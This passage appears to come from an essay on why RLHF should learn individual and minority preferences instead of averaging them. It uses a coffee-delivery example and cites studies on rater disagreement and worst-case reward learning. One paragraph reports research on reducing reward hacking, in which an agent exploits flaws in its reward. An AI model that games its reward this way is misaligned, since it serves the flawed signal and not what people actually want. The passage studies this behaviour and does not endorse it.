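If the system treats all disagreement as noise, it will always serve this owner coffee at 59.5 degrees. Partial pooling moves the temperature in the right direction, but after two corrections it reaches one that neither group likes. A model that allows for two groups gives odds of about 58 to 1 that the owner belongs to the smaller one, so the cautious response to a few odd corrections here is to enlarge the ontology.

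*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that current RLHF is wrong to average preferences and treat disagreement as noise. The harm accumulates for anyone in the minority on several matters at once, such as formality, detail and style.

Ali and colleagues measured how discarding disagreement among raters affects a model's toxicity. Participants differed in at least one rating in 85 percent of cases, though many of these differences may have been one-point slips. Groups also differed systematically. Men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than models trained on the majority rating. However, keeping every rating also gave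 the models about three times as many ratings to learn from, which may explain part of the gain, and lower toxicity doesn't prove that the models served minorities better.

Replacing one average with an average for each demographic group would not solve the problem, because raters within each group also disagree. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on the same scale. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead models individual and group preferences together, and finds its majority and minority groups by clustering users. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method designed for diversity can fail if its last step selects one acceptable answer and discards the others.

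Some safety methods make the opposite error more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers an action's reward when annotators disagree about it. In simulations, this reduced reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, by up to 93.6 percent. But annotators also disagree about an action that a few people badly need and everyone else considers pointless, so the agent would learn to undervalue it.

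The test for a shared feature can also fail minorities if the system looks only at average predictions. If 2 percent of owners avoid evening coffee as strongly as the first one did, the concept saves 0.276 bits per delivery in their homes but less than 0.006 on average across all homes. The system should therefore check the gain for each person or group separately. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that aggregate scores can hide differences between subgroups. Its method, which lets the strength of preferences vary, preserved subgroup preferences better while remaining competitive on average.

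The strength of a preference matters, and a choice alone doesn't show it. Suppose 98 of 100 owners accept cinnamon in their coffee and 2 refuse it. The refusals may be slips, or the two owners may be allergic. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose cinnamon is worth 1 unit to an owner who likes it, an allergic reaction is worth −100, and asking an owner is worth −0.2.

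| Policy for 100 owners | Loss if the refusals were slips | Loss if two owners are allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Always add cinnamon | 0 | 200 |
| Never add it | 100 | 98 |
| Ask each owner once | 20 | 20 |

Asking has the smallest worst-case loss, and if the company can't ask, it should leave the cinnamon out. Choosing by worst-case loss doesn't account for how likely each explanation is, so one far-fetched but terrible possibility could decide every case. The company still has to judge which explanations are plausible enough to include.
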